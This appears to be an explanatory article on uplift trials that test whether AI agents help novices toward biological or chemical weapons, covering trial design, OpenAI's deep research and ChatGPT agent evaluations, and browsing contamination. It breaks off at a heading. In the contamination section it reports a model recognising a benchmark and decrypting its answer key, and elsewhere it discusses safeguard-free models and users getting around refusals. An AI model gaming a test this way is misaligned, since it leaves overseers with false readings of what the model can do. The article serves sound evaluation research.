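# Deep-research agents and human-agent teams in biological and chemical misuse uplift trials

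## What an uplift trial measures, and what an agent changes

An uplift trial measures how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without one. AI developers and outside research groups run such trials to find out whether a new system would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Volunteers attempt a task that resembles part of that work, some with the system and some with only the internet, and experts grade the results without knowing who had the system. Early trials tested chatbots, while several from 2025 and 2026 tested agents. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal that a person has set, using tools such as a web browser.

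Developers also test models on exam questions without human participants, and the models do very well. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, pointed out that such scores did not show whether a novice could use a model to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't do. Answering that question requires an experiment with novices.

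In its simplest form uplift is a subtraction. The participants with the AI system make up the treatment arm, those without it the control arm, and

$$\text{uplift} = \bar{Y}_{\text{treatment}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

where each $\bar{Y}$ is the mean score of an arm. Nothing guarantees a positive result. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, who interviewed 16 people with experience of running these trials, note that some studies find no improvement from AI at all. Researchers sometimes report a ratio instead of a difference. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found novices with language models 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A ratio is hard to read without its base: if the control arm had 5% of its answers right, that factor would bring the treatment arm to about 21%, and from a base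 of 20% it would reach 83%.

The word "uplift" has more than one meaning. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has used it for the change in score from one model version to the next, a comparison that involves no human participants. A reader who compares system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's testing and safeguards, should check which meaning applies in each.

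### The parts of a trial

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a task that stands in for one part of the route to making one: a quiz, a written plan, or a laboratory procedure with harmless materials. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, reports advice from interviews with people who had run trials. A written plan lets participants choose among many methods, but many of the interviewees thought it a highly dubious proxy for carrying out the work. A laboratory task is a closer proxy, though the organisers may be able to equip the room for only one method. Both kinds of task cover only the route that the researchers chose, so finding no uplift there does not rule out uplift on another route.

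The participants are stand-ins too, because researchers can't recruit terrorists. Most researchers decide which traits of the feared user matter and recruit people who have them. They have to define "novice", for example as someone with little or no laboratory experience. For convenience, a company may instead test its own employees, who tend to be more comfortable with technology than many of the people it worries about, or people with security clearances, who may know too much about the subject. Colleagues may also help one another, even though the trial is meant to measure individuals.

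Researchers then randomly assign who gets the AI system. If participants chose for themselves, motivated and technically able people would be more likely to join the treatment arm, and would raise its score for reasons unrelated to the system. Random assignment removes that bias on average, but the arms of a small trial can still differ by chance. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends that researchers measure each person's subject knowledge and skill with AI beforehand, and randomise within groups of similar people.

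The control arm usually has ordinary internet access, because a would-be attacker has that anyway. Keeping AI out of it has become difficult because AI-written answers now appear in search results and on many of the pages they lead to. Participants can also cheat. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a control patient in a drug trial probably cannot get the drug, whereas anyone can open a chatbot at home. Organisers use supervised rooms and locked-down laptops, and sometimes offer an amnesty at the end so that participants can admit to a breach without penalty. Undetected cheating raises the control score, so the trial understates the uplift.

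The treatment arm has everything the control arm has, plus the system under test, which participants are free to ignore. The usual analysis counts participants in the arm they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did, so the trial measures the effect of having access, which can be smaller than the effect of using the system well. Training participants to use the system narrows this gap and is one form of elicitation, the effort to draw out a system's best performance. McCaslin and colleagues warn that training only the treatment arm may also give its participants subject knowledge, and suggest training both arms. Pay matters for a similar reason, because the attackers being modeled are persistent and volunteers on a flat fee may lose interest.

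At the end, subject experts grade the work against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer must contain. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which biodefence experts graded written plans this way and also counted critical failures, the errors that would make a whole plan fail. A plan may score points on nearly every rubric item and still contain a critical failure. Blind grading in principle keeps the experts' opinion of AI out of the scores, but a long, smoothly written report with a reference in every paragraph may reveal that AI was used. Participants always know which arm they are in, so some of the measured effect may come from confidence, or from disappointment in the control arm.

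An early trial with all of these parts is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and within each group assigned half to the internet alone and half to the internet plus GPT-4. Everyone did five short research tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised mean accuracy by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 25 people in an arm. Suppose that individual scores had a standard deviation of two points, a figure picked only for illustration. The standard error of the difference would then be

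$$2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{25}+\tfrac{1}{25}} \approx 0.57$$

and a 95% confidence interval would reach about 1.1 points either side of the estimate. An uplift of 0.88 would sit inside that margin. The study is now history, and its GPT-4 had no browser or any other tool.

### From a chat to an agent

In a harmless example, a participant who has never studied plants is asked to review the literature on a fungal disease of wheat, particularly how well resistant varieties hold up in the field.

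In a chat session, she starts by asking what the disease is. The answer mentions resistance genes, which are new to her, so she asks about those. She then asks for field trials, gets a list of papers, and finds when she looks them up that one does not exist. Two others contradict each other, but she has to notice this herself before she can ask about it. By the end of the afternoon she has thirty answers and still has to write the review, deciding what to include and in what order.

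In an agent session, she types one request for a ten-page review, with references, of the field evidence on resistant varieties. The agent splits the goal into searches, opens the papers, follows up their references, discards those about other crops, compares the findings and writes the text. Half an hour later she has a finished document. An agent that searches and reads many sources and returns a written, cited report is called a deep-research system. She can ask for corrections if she knows enough to spot errors.

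Both sessions produce a document that an expert can grade, and the subtraction is the same. But in the chat, her own questions limit the result. If she doesn't think to ask whether resistance fades after some years, the review probably won't mention it. The agent may find the point on its own while reading, and it can produce a competent review even from a vague request. She may only have to choose the goal and decide whether to accept the review.

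OpenAI designed the GPT-4 study on the premise, reasonable in 2024, that a model often gives better information when a person steers it, corrects its mistakes and follows up. Zhang has since found that language models working alone often outscored the novices using them, so it is an open question how much the person contributes to an agent's uplift.

Chatbot and agent sessions overlap. Someone can use an agent like a chatbot, giving it one small task at a time, and many chatbots now run a few searches before they answer. Sessions vary in how much work the participant delegates without directing the steps, and this can differ widely even between two people in the same treatment arm using the same product on the same day.

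### What an agentic treatment arm has to specify

For a chatbot without tools, the name of the model and the state of its safeguards describe most of the treatment. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions and runs its steps. If the harness changes, the trial tests a different system, even if the model is the same.

OpenAI conceded in 2024 that browsing and data analysis could have made GPT-4 noticeably more useful to its participants. A browser also changes the comparison with the control arm, because both arms then draw on the same web and the uplift includes whatever the agent finds there that a person with a search engine would have missed. In a laboratory, the relevant tool may be a camera. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of live video from the bench, which a model could use to help with troubleshooting. They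 ask developers to report which tools and scaffolding (another word for much of the harness) the treatment arm had.

Time and usage limits hardly matter for a chatbot that answers in seconds, but an agent may work for half an hour on one request, a tenth of a five-hour session. If the product also allows only a few runs a day, participants cannot learn by trial and error how to phrase a request, and one badly chosen goal wastes a good part of their allowance. A low score could then reflect the limits more than the agent. Refusals also matter more with an agent, because a participant whose agent stops halfway may lose the whole run rather than a single question.

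How much participants delegate is harder to specify, because they decide it themselves and the organisers can only observe. Practitioners told McCaslin and colleagues that people in treatment arms often use the AI less than the researchers expected, and that some rely on it too much and forget they also have the internet. In the GPT-4 study, a few participants never used the model and a few used nothing else. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* criticises existing reporting standards for giving no guidance on how to document an AI system's degree of autonomy, or how people modified or accepted its output. It proposes logging activity and defining compliance in advance, for example as using the assigned system on more than 80% of tasks. With an agent, though, a count of tasks or messages can mislead, because one message may hand over the entire job,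 while thirty may come from someone who makes every decision herself. A more informative record would show what the participant asked for in each message and how much of the agent's text reached the final answer.

The product may also change during the trial. Of the nine difficulties Paskov and colleagues describe, this is the only one they consider specific to language models. One practitioner saw a model start refusing far more often although its name had not changed, and could no longer get the earlier version. An update that reaches all participants at once makes the result harder to interpret, because the trial has measured more than one version of the system. If it reaches only some of them, it also undermines the comparison between participants. The risk is small in a trial that lasts an afternoon but considerable in one that lasts weeks. It is greater with an agent, whose search tool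 and harness can change as well as the model. The remedy is a frozen version, which usually only the developer can supply.

Some trials give participants several AI products rather than one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices, in which the treatment arm could switch freely among models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. This design is suited to measuring how AI in general affected novices' performance in the summer of 2025, but a developer deciding whether to release a particular model needs a trial that isolates that model's effect.

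### The thresholds behind the trials

Developers' safety policies set capability thresholds above which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field, and the help must exceed what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI requires robust safeguards before it releases such a model. The higher threshold, Critical, covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can run the full production cycle through connected equipment without human intervention. An uplift trial cannot test the ability to run production without human intervention, because there is no human performance to compare.

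Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has its own two thresholds. CB-1 concerns help with known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns novel ones, and a model reaches it when it can replace the scarce expertise they would require. High capability and CB-1 thus call for trials with novices. Specialists are the obvious participants in a CB-2 trial, which would test whether the system supplies what even they lack.

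Uplift trials match the companies' thresholds only loosely. OpenAI's baseline is 2021, but a control participant in 2026 has a web full of AI-written answers. As the web improves, the control score rises and the measured uplift falls, even if the model is just as capable. Neither company's definition specifies how many points of uplift amount to meaningful help, and OpenAI admitted in 2024 that it did not know what increase in access to information would be dangerous. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices; OpenAI, for example, treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability as a precaution. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version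 of OpenAI's framework was on its way, but in *Path to Astra*, of 1 September 2026, the company was still applying the framework's thresholds to its newest model.

### Helpful-only models and released products

A trial's bearing on these thresholds also depends on which version of the model participants use. For testing, developers keep helpful-only models, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Anthropic gave its participants Claude with safeguards removed, reasoning that this more accurately shows the most the technology can do. A released product is trained to refuse and often also has classifiers, separate programs that monitor inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* ran with the classifiers off. Turning them off does not by itself make a model helpful-only, because the refusal training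 is part of the model.

A trial of a helpful-only model estimates how much help the system could give if every safeguard failed, while a trial of the released product estimates how much help an outsider would get today with the safeguards in place. A low score for the product could mean that the model knows too little or that the safeguards worked. McCaslin and colleagues cite the concern that a developer who reports only safeguarded results makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. But if the helpful-only model runs in a bare test interface, its trial misses how much the browser and harness add to the released agent's usefulness.

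In the GPT-4 study, OpenAI gave the biologists a research version of the model that did not refuse and gave the students the standard version. Refusals appeared in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the biologists'. The biologists also had the larger uplift, but the design cannot separate the effect of their training from the effect of a more compliant model.

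## OpenAI's deep research: an agent tested without participants, February 2025

In February 2025 OpenAI released deep research, an agent that does the searching that participants in the GPT-4 study did themselves. OpenAI rated the agent's biological and chemical risk without running a trial. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing deep research* (2025), each request took 5 to 30 minutes, and Pro subscribers could make up to 100 requests a month.

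Deep research ran on an early version of o3 that OpenAI had trained to browse the web using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), some tasks had one correct answer, others were open-ended and had a rubric, and a second model graded the attempts. The model learned to search, click, scroll, read files, run calculations and write up what it found. Its pass rate on a set of expert-level tasks rose with the number of tool calls OpenAI allowed, so a test that cut it off early would have underrated it.

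### Question sets in place of participants

OpenAI published the card on 25 February, three weeks after the launch, as it prepared to widen access. It had tested two versions of the model. One lacked the final safety training and stayed inside the company, so it was close to a helpful-only model; the other was the released product. OpenAI ran them with browsing on and off, and adapted the harness to the type of test. Outside experts also questioned the model, but nobody compared people who had the agent with people who didn't. (Some participants in a later laboratory trial did use deep research.)

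SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, supplied 350 multiple-choice questions on troubleshooting virology experiments. The questions had never appeared online, so the agent could not look up the answers while researching the virology. With browsing, the version of deep research without safety training answered 62% correctly and the released version answered 55%. OpenAI put the human average on this set at 40% in a later system card.

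The open-ended protocol questions went much worse. OpenAI took 108 questions about common laboratory protocols, each with a serious error planted in the procedure, and asked the model how to fix it. The released version got 28% right with browsing and 27% without, the best scores of any model in the test. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience answered the same questions. The median expert scored 42%, and the experts' consensus 54%. The one-point effect of browsing amounts to about one question. The gap to the experts is harder to put down to luck. If the 108 questions were a random sample of all such questions, a score of 28% would have a standard error of

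$$\sqrt{\tfrac{0.28 \times 0.72}{108}} \approx 0.043$$

or about four points, and the median expert is 14 points away. OpenAI's own intervals treat the questions as fixed and count only the variation between repeated attempts, which the company concedes can make them too narrow.

Safety training had uneven effects. On long written questions about creating a biological threat, the internal version without it scored above 20% in every category, while the released version refused and scored zero on the physical steps. On virology troubleshooting the difference was only seven points, and on the protocol questions the released version scored higher. The model probably kept answering troubleshooting questions because they look like ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI's tests may also have understated what the internal version could do, since its final stage of training was different.

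Another unpublished set tested tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up at the bench and rarely write down. Deep research scored 68% without browsing and 72% with it, compared with 80% for the experts' consensus. OpenAI called the difference between the agent's two scores a "4% uplift" from browsing.

OpenAI had announced a rating of Medium the day after the launch, on the scale of Low, Medium, High and Critical that it used at the time. For biology, Medium meant that the model could help experts plan the reproduction of a known threat. OpenAI added in the card that several biology tests showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, which would have rated High. It expected them to reach that level soon. OpenAI's rules allowed it to release only models that rated Medium or lower with their safeguards in place. Experts who had seen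 the results and briefly used both versions judged that deep research would not fully enable the average novice.

OpenAI had no scores for novices, which it needed to support a claim about them. The experts who answered the protocol questions cannot replace a control arm of novices. The agent got 28% of those questions right, well below the median expert. It could still help novices a good deal if they would get 5% right with the internet alone, but it could hardly help them if they would get 25%. The "on the cusp" warning was reasonable, but OpenAI could not have used more tests of this kind to determine when a model had crossed the threshold.

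### How browsing contaminates a test

If someone has posted a test's answers online, an agent with a browser can copy them and score higher without being more capable. OpenAI calls this browsing-based contamination. The older precaution of keeping test questions out of the training data does not prevent it, because the agent finds the answers during the test.

OpenAI measured the effect in full only for its hacking exercises. Each exercise hides secret text in a deliberately vulnerable computer system, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. OpenAI used more than 100 public exercises at three levels of difficulty, and earlier players had posted solutions to many of them. It first counted how many exercises the model solved at least once in twelve attempts. By that count, browsing seemed to help the released version, which solved 55% of the college-level exercises without it and 91%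 with it.

OpenAI then removed the browsing attempts in which the model had found crucial hints, or the secret text itself, in someone's write-up. This left some exercises with fewer than twelve attempts, so OpenAI compared the success rates of single attempts instead.

| Level | Twelve attempts, no browsing | Twelve attempts, browsing | One attempt, browsing | One attempt, browsing, contaminated runs removed |
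|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 82% | 92% | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| College | 55% | 91% | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 47% | 70% | 29.6% | 17.7% |

After the removal, the single-attempt rates with and without browsing were within the margin of error of each other. Most of the browser's apparent benefit had come from other people's solutions.

Giving credit for one success in twelve makes such leaks look larger. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. Take an exercise that the model cannot solve at all, and let it stumble on the solution online in one attempt out of ten. Then

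$$1-(1-0.1)^{12} \approx 0.72$$

and the model would usually get credit for an exercise it never solved.

Discarding runs introduces its own bias. A model may look for hints mainly when it is stuck, which leaves only the easy attempts. Or it may find hints to exercises it would have solved anyway, in which case discarding those runs removes legitimate successes. Rerunning the affected problems with the leaks blocked avoids this. In a revised system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported doing so for 11 leaked solutions on a public browsing test. The model still solved 8 of the 11 problems, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 as wrong would have lowered its score almost four times as much.

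For the biology sets that other researchers had already published, OpenAI checked for contamination more simply, by comparing scores with and without browsing. It took the one-point gap on the protocol questions as a sign that contamination had little impact. That inference is shaky because browsing can also distract a model, and a few copied answers might offset losses elsewhere. OpenAI had reported that a helpful-only o3 with browsing scored 43% on the same questions, just above the median expert. In the July 2025 card for ChatGPT agent, which combined deep research with control of a browser, OpenAI lowered that figure to below the median after "further decontamination efforts". It still used these questions, alongside newer sets, in its card for a later model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

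However, an agent can open a page containing the answer and gain almost nothing. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked the pages that Google's Gemini Deep Research opened for 100 medical exam questions. For 60 of them, it visited a page with both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so leaked answers could raise its score only slightly. The researchers also followed an open-source agent, Tongyi Deep Research, step by step on the same exam. Its provisional answers were right 8% of the time when it met a leaked answer (counting missing answers as wrong) and 90% of the time one step later. Pages that gave only the question or its context brought no consistent benefit. An audit therefore has to establish whether the agent saw the answer, and a list of suspicious sites is too coarse to show this.

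### Remedies

In the card, OpenAI committed to blocking sites that carry answers, building classifiers to estimate the effect of contamination, and writing new tests whose solutions are not online. At launch, it had already blocked several sites for one public test after finding that the answers had leaked widely.

Blocking catches only some of the leaks. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran agents from the search company Perplexity on three public question sets. For about 3% of the questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. Blocking the site cut accuracy on those questions by about 15%, but other sites may hold the same material. Test authors often embed a marker string so that developers can filter the test out of training data, but some people who re-uploaded the tests had removed the string.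 Access controls on the original don't restrict access to such copies. Han and colleagues also expected that more capable agents might get past simple encryption. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) describes a case in which a model recognised the test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

Limiting the search to pages older than the test is no safer. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues tested search engines' date filters on forecasting questions. They still found pages that directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions with Google and 55% with DuckDuckGo.

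Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of documents and publishing complete search logs. The logs would help with any test. A closed collection, however, takes away the open web, and much of the value of a deep-research system lies in finding obscure material there. Curated sources can also leak answers. An agent from the company Valyu, which appears to search restricted or curated sources such as PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, retrieved no leaked answers on the medical exam but did so 78% of the time on a question set built from PubMed abstracts. Unpublished questions like SecureBio's virology set seem the best option because the browser can stay on, but they are laborious to write and one careless posting can ruin them.

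### Contamination in a trial with people

When an agent takes a test alone, every copied answer is a false success. In an uplift trial, the control arm can search too, so an answer that everybody finds adds nothing to the difference between the arms. A copied answer counts as help from the agent only if the agent finds it faster or for more participants.

Let $q_T$ and $q_C$ be the shares of the treatment and control arms that come across a full answer online, and $a_T$ and $a_C$ the average scores, from 0 to 1, of those who don't. If finding the answer brings full marks, then

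$$\text{uplift} = \big[q_T + (1-q_T)\,a_T\big] - \big[q_C + (1-q_C)\,a_C\big]$$

Suppose both arms would score 0.2 without the answer and 1 with it, and the agent finds it for 80% of its users while 30% of the control arm find it themselves. The uplift is then $(0.8-0.3)(1-0.2) = 0.4$, or 40 points out of 100, all from searching. Those points belong in the result if the agent found a published scientific method that an attacker would also need, and blocking the page would have hidden that real help. They should be excluded if the agent found the trial's own rubric, because an attacker doesn't work to a rubric.

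A leaked rubric can also make uplift look smaller than it is. If half of each arm finds it, the formula reduces to $0.5\,(a_T - a_C)$, which is half the true difference. A leak can therefore bias the result in either direction, and readers can't tell which from the final scores alone.

The advantage of an agent's speed depends on the trial's time limit. OpenAI advertised deep research as doing in tens of minutes what would take a person many hours. In a five-hour session, a control participant may never reach a page that the agent opens in ten minutes, but over several weeks she probably will. A short trial therefore shows a larger benefit from the agent's searching than a long one would, and an attacker with months to spare is more like a participant in the long trial.

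OpenAI deleted the contaminated attempts from its hacking exercises, but this method does not work for trials with human participants. Deleting everyone who found the rubric would remove the most diligent searchers from the control arm. In the treatment arm, it would mostly remove people whose agent happened to find the rubric, so the two arms would no longer be comparable. Organisers have to keep the task and the rubric offline beforehand, block the same sites for both arms, and save the browsing histories of people as well as agents. If part of the rubric leaks anyway, they can drop those items for every participant, which leaves the random assignment intact.

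## ChatGPT agent: a trial with novices and a safeguarded product, July 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, five months after deep research, and this time it ran a trial with novices. The product combined deep research, browser control and a terminal for running code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports the trial along with several tests by specialists. The novices scored about the same with the safeguarded product as without it. The specialists used a helpful-only version and thought it could help some people a great deal. These findings are compatible because the two groups used different versions.

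### Two one-hour quizzes

OpenAI ran the trial in two waves. The first used experienced red teamers, people who attack AI systems to find their faults, to check that the method worked. They had no background in biosafety. For the second, an outside firm organised contractors with backgrounds in science and technology fields other than biology. These contractors roughly match the novice in OpenAI's definition of High capability, though that novice has a basic technical background in a relevant field, which a programmer may not have. OpenAI did not say whether the published scores include the red teamers, which matters because red teamers have practice in getting AI systems to answer.

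OpenAI asked participants to spend at least a day getting used to the agent. Each participant then took two 60-minute quizzes, each with 10 to 15 long-answer questions about creating a known biological threat. Participants had search engines and other resources but no language model for one quiz, and ChatGPT agent for the other. Graders followed a rubric that gave partial credit for specific and complete answers. OpenAI did not report whether the graders knew which answers were written with the agent.

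| | Without the agent | With the agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz A | 44.7% ± 4.3 (n=38) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (n=48) | +5.8 points |
| Quiz B | 37.8% ± 7.4 (n=48) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (n=33) | −0.9 points |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. If all questions carried equal weight, one full answer earned about 7 to 10 points, so the gain on quiz A was less than one extra answer. The control group, who had no training in biology, earned around 40% of the points in an hour with a search engine.

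### What OpenAI's statistical test could detect

OpenAI measured the effect as Cohen's $d$, the difference between the arms divided by the standard deviation of the scores, $s$:

$$d = \frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{treatment}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}}{s}$$

OpenAI designed the study to detect an effect of $d = 0.6$, which it called large, and then tested whether the effect exceeded 0.6. The p-values were 0.95 for quiz A and 0.99 for quiz B. OpenAI concluded from these results that the agent had no large effect on participants' ability to answer the questions.

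A non-significant result does not establish that the effect is 0.6 or smaller, because OpenAI's test assumes this and rejects the assumption only if the scores are too high to fit it. If the true effect were exactly 0.6, the test would still come out non-significant 95 times in 100. For quiz A, multiplying the half-width of each arm's published interval by $\sqrt{n}$ and dividing by 1.96 gives an approximate standard deviation of 14 points without the agent and 28 with it. The pooled figure is about 23, so $d = 0.6$ corresponds to a lead of about 14 points. For a significant result, the treatment arm would have needed a lead of about 22 points, because the lead had to exceed 14 by more than chance could explain. A lead of 15 points would therefore have counted as non-significant, as would no lead at all.

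The same p-values are also evidence against an effect of 0.6 or more. If the effect were 0.6, a difference as small as the one OpenAI observed would occur about 5% of the time on quiz A ($1 - 0.95$) and 1% of the time on quiz B ($1 - 0.99$). OpenAI's conclusion is therefore reasonable, although the evidence from quiz A is only moderate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.005 for novel claims about the effects of AI, and neither quiz meets it.

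It also recommends reporting effect sizes with intervals, which in this case tells a reader more than the test does. The half-widths of two independent means combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so for quiz A

$$5.8 \pm \sqrt{4.3^2 + 7.9^2} \approx 5.8 \pm 9.0$$

or from about −3 to +15 points. The agent may have been a slight hindrance, or it may have raised scores by a third. For quiz B the interval runs from about −13 to +11. When the card says later on that novices "were unable to gain significant uplift", the statement is true only in the statistical sense of "significant".

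Whether 15 points would be alarming depends on the threshold, and OpenAI did not explain why it chose 0.6. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon study of plans written by 527 non-experts, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) counted an increase as meaningful if it was statistically significant, covered at least 10% of the scale, and appeared in two separate comparisons. They found no such increase for chemical or biological plans. On OpenAI's quizzes, 10% of the scale is 10 points, which lies inside both intervals, so by Amazon's 10% threshold OpenAI's trial did not rule out a meaningful effect on either quiz.

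Another advantage of setting the threshold in points rather than standard deviations is that it doesn't depend on how spread out the scores are. If an agent helps some users a lot and others hardly at all, the scores spread out, and a larger $s$ makes $d$ smaller. On quiz A, the spread with the agent was twice the spread without it. If OpenAI had divided by the control arm's standard deviation alone, as is also common, $d = 0.6$ would have meant a lead of only 8 points, well inside the interval.

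The spread of scores matters for risk because a few very successful users may be more dangerous than a small average gain. As an illustration, if the scores on quiz A followed a bell curve, fewer than 1 in 100 people without the agent would have scored above 80%, compared with about 1 in 7 with it. On quiz B the scores were widely spread in both arms, so the agent may not be the cause of the spread, and finding out would require the individual scores. In the GPT-4 study, OpenAI counted how many people reached at least 8 out of 10 on each task, but it published no such count for ChatGPT agent.

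Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, had already objected to the statistical test in the GPT-4 study. OpenAI had corrected for making many comparisons, which makes it harder for any one result to count as significant. Marcus argued that the correction was unnecessary because the study had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction. The company had also written that missing a real risk could be far worse than raising a false alarm. On that view, the most important number from the 2025 trial is the upper end of the interval, which the system card does not report.

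### Who took which quiz, and in what order

Everyone took both quizzes, which explains the odd group sizes. Most likely, 38 people took quiz A without the agent and quiz B with it, and 48 did the reverse. This design, in which each participant experiences both conditions, is called a crossover. Five of the 38 would then lack a score for the quiz with the agent.

If OpenAI had assigned each of the 86 people by coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 38 and 48 would occur about a third of the time. But OpenAI did not say that it assigned people at random, and without random assignment the larger group might have been better at such quizzes to begin with. If the five people with missing scores gave up because the agent refused or stalled, leaving them out overstates how much the agent helped. Counting them as zeros would lower the average on quiz B with the agent from 36.9% to about 32%.

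In a crossover, averaging the two differences cancels out any constant gap in ability between the groups, because each group is tested once with the agent and once without. The average is about 2.5 points, with an interval of roughly −5 to +10 if all four sets of scores are treated as independent. They aren't independent, because the same people took both quizzes. OpenAI did not publish an analysis of each person's change from one quiz to the other, which would probably have given a narrower interval.

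What the average cannot cancel is the effect of order. The card describes the quiz with the agent as the "second quiz", which suggests that everybody took it last. In that case

$$\text{measured difference} = \text{uplift} + \text{order effect}$$

for both quizzes. Practice with the format could make the order effect positive, and tiredness could make it negative. If fatigue cost people 5 points in the second hour, an uplift of 7.5 points would have shown up as 2.5. Letting half the participants begin with the agent would help, but those people might then carry what they had learned from it into the quiz without it.

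Amazon's design avoids the problem but needs more participants. Gupta and colleagues used three groups for each type of weapon, with around 45 people in most groups. One group worked only with the model, another worked only without it, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. Comparing the first-day plans shows how much the model helps someone start from nothing, without any order effect. The revisions show how much the model improves existing work, although they also include any improvement that the extra day alone would have produced. In at least one domain, the two comparisons found significant changes in opposite directions, so a single crossover average can hide a lot about when the model helps.

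### Sixty minutes

Participants had an hour to write ten to fifteen long answers, or four to six minutes for each. Participants in the GPT-4 study spent about 20 to 30 minutes on each task. If ChatGPT agent was as slow on these questions as deep research could be, someone who submitted them one at a time would have run out of time, while someone who pasted in the whole quiz at the start might have finished comfortably. The score would then depend partly on how much each participant delegated, and OpenAI published nothing about this.

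The direction of the bias is hard to guess. Time pressure also hurts the control arm, whose members have to find and read every source themselves, and this would increase the measured benefit of a fast agent. Slow runs and refusals would reduce it. A second, longer session would have shown which effect was larger.

An hour-long trial can't test persistence. In its own threat model, its account of how an attacker would proceed, OpenAI assumes that someone would need to use the product for weeks or months to cause serious harm. Yet the card cites the novice trial as evidence that users are unlikely to assemble dangerous help bit by bit across sessions, which participants could not try in one graded hour with the agent. McCaslin and colleagues likewise warn that novices may learn very different amounts from AI over days than over weeks or months, though they acknowledge that long studies may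 not be feasible before a release. METR also concluded from the later eight-week laboratory trial that rigorous long studies do not fit commercial release schedules. The main reason to use an hour-long quiz is probably that it does fit those schedules.

### Why the safeguards matter to the result

The system card reports the trial in its chapter on safeguards rather than with the tests of the model's capabilities. Participants used a pre-release version of the product. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse requests for help with weapons and to give only general answers on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Its monitors covered users' messages, the model's answers and the agent's use of tools.

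The rubric rewarded specific, complete answers, which the safeguards exist to withhold. Roughly,

$$\text{uplift from the product} = \text{uplift from the unrestricted model} - \text{loss to safeguards}$$

and the trial measured only the left-hand side. An uplift of 2 points could come from a model worth 3 points with safeguards that remove 1, or from a model worth 30 points with safeguards that remove 28. In the latter case, anybody who got around the safeguards would gain far more than the trial suggests.

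A third arm with a helpful-only agent would separate the two quantities. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without safeguards, and later work shows how much the results can differ. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on an OpenAI model from 2026, the version without safeguards set a new high score on a sensitive design task, while the version OpenAI planned to launch refused it outright. Either result alone would badly mislead a reader about the model or the product.

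There are good reasons to leave out such an arm, since it would give dozens of novices unrestricted help with questions about weapons. In the GPT-4 study, OpenAI let only vetted experts use the unrestricted model, at a supervised site where it confiscated their phones. It also limited the total number of participants so that fewer people would learn sensitive material. A harmless substitute task would reduce the danger, but it might not trigger the safeguards, so it would suit the unrestricted arm better than the safeguarded one.

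The trial was imperfect even as a measure of what users would get at launch. OpenAI was still fixing faults that other testers had found, so the novices may have faced weaker safeguards than the public did. On the other hand, contractors with only an hour had little reason to spend it looking for a way around a refusal. A determined user would keep trying, and OpenAI had separate teams of biosafety experts and security researchers test for that. The novice trial mostly shows what happens when an inexperienced person asks for help and does not try very hard to get past refusals.

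### What specialists found without the safeguards

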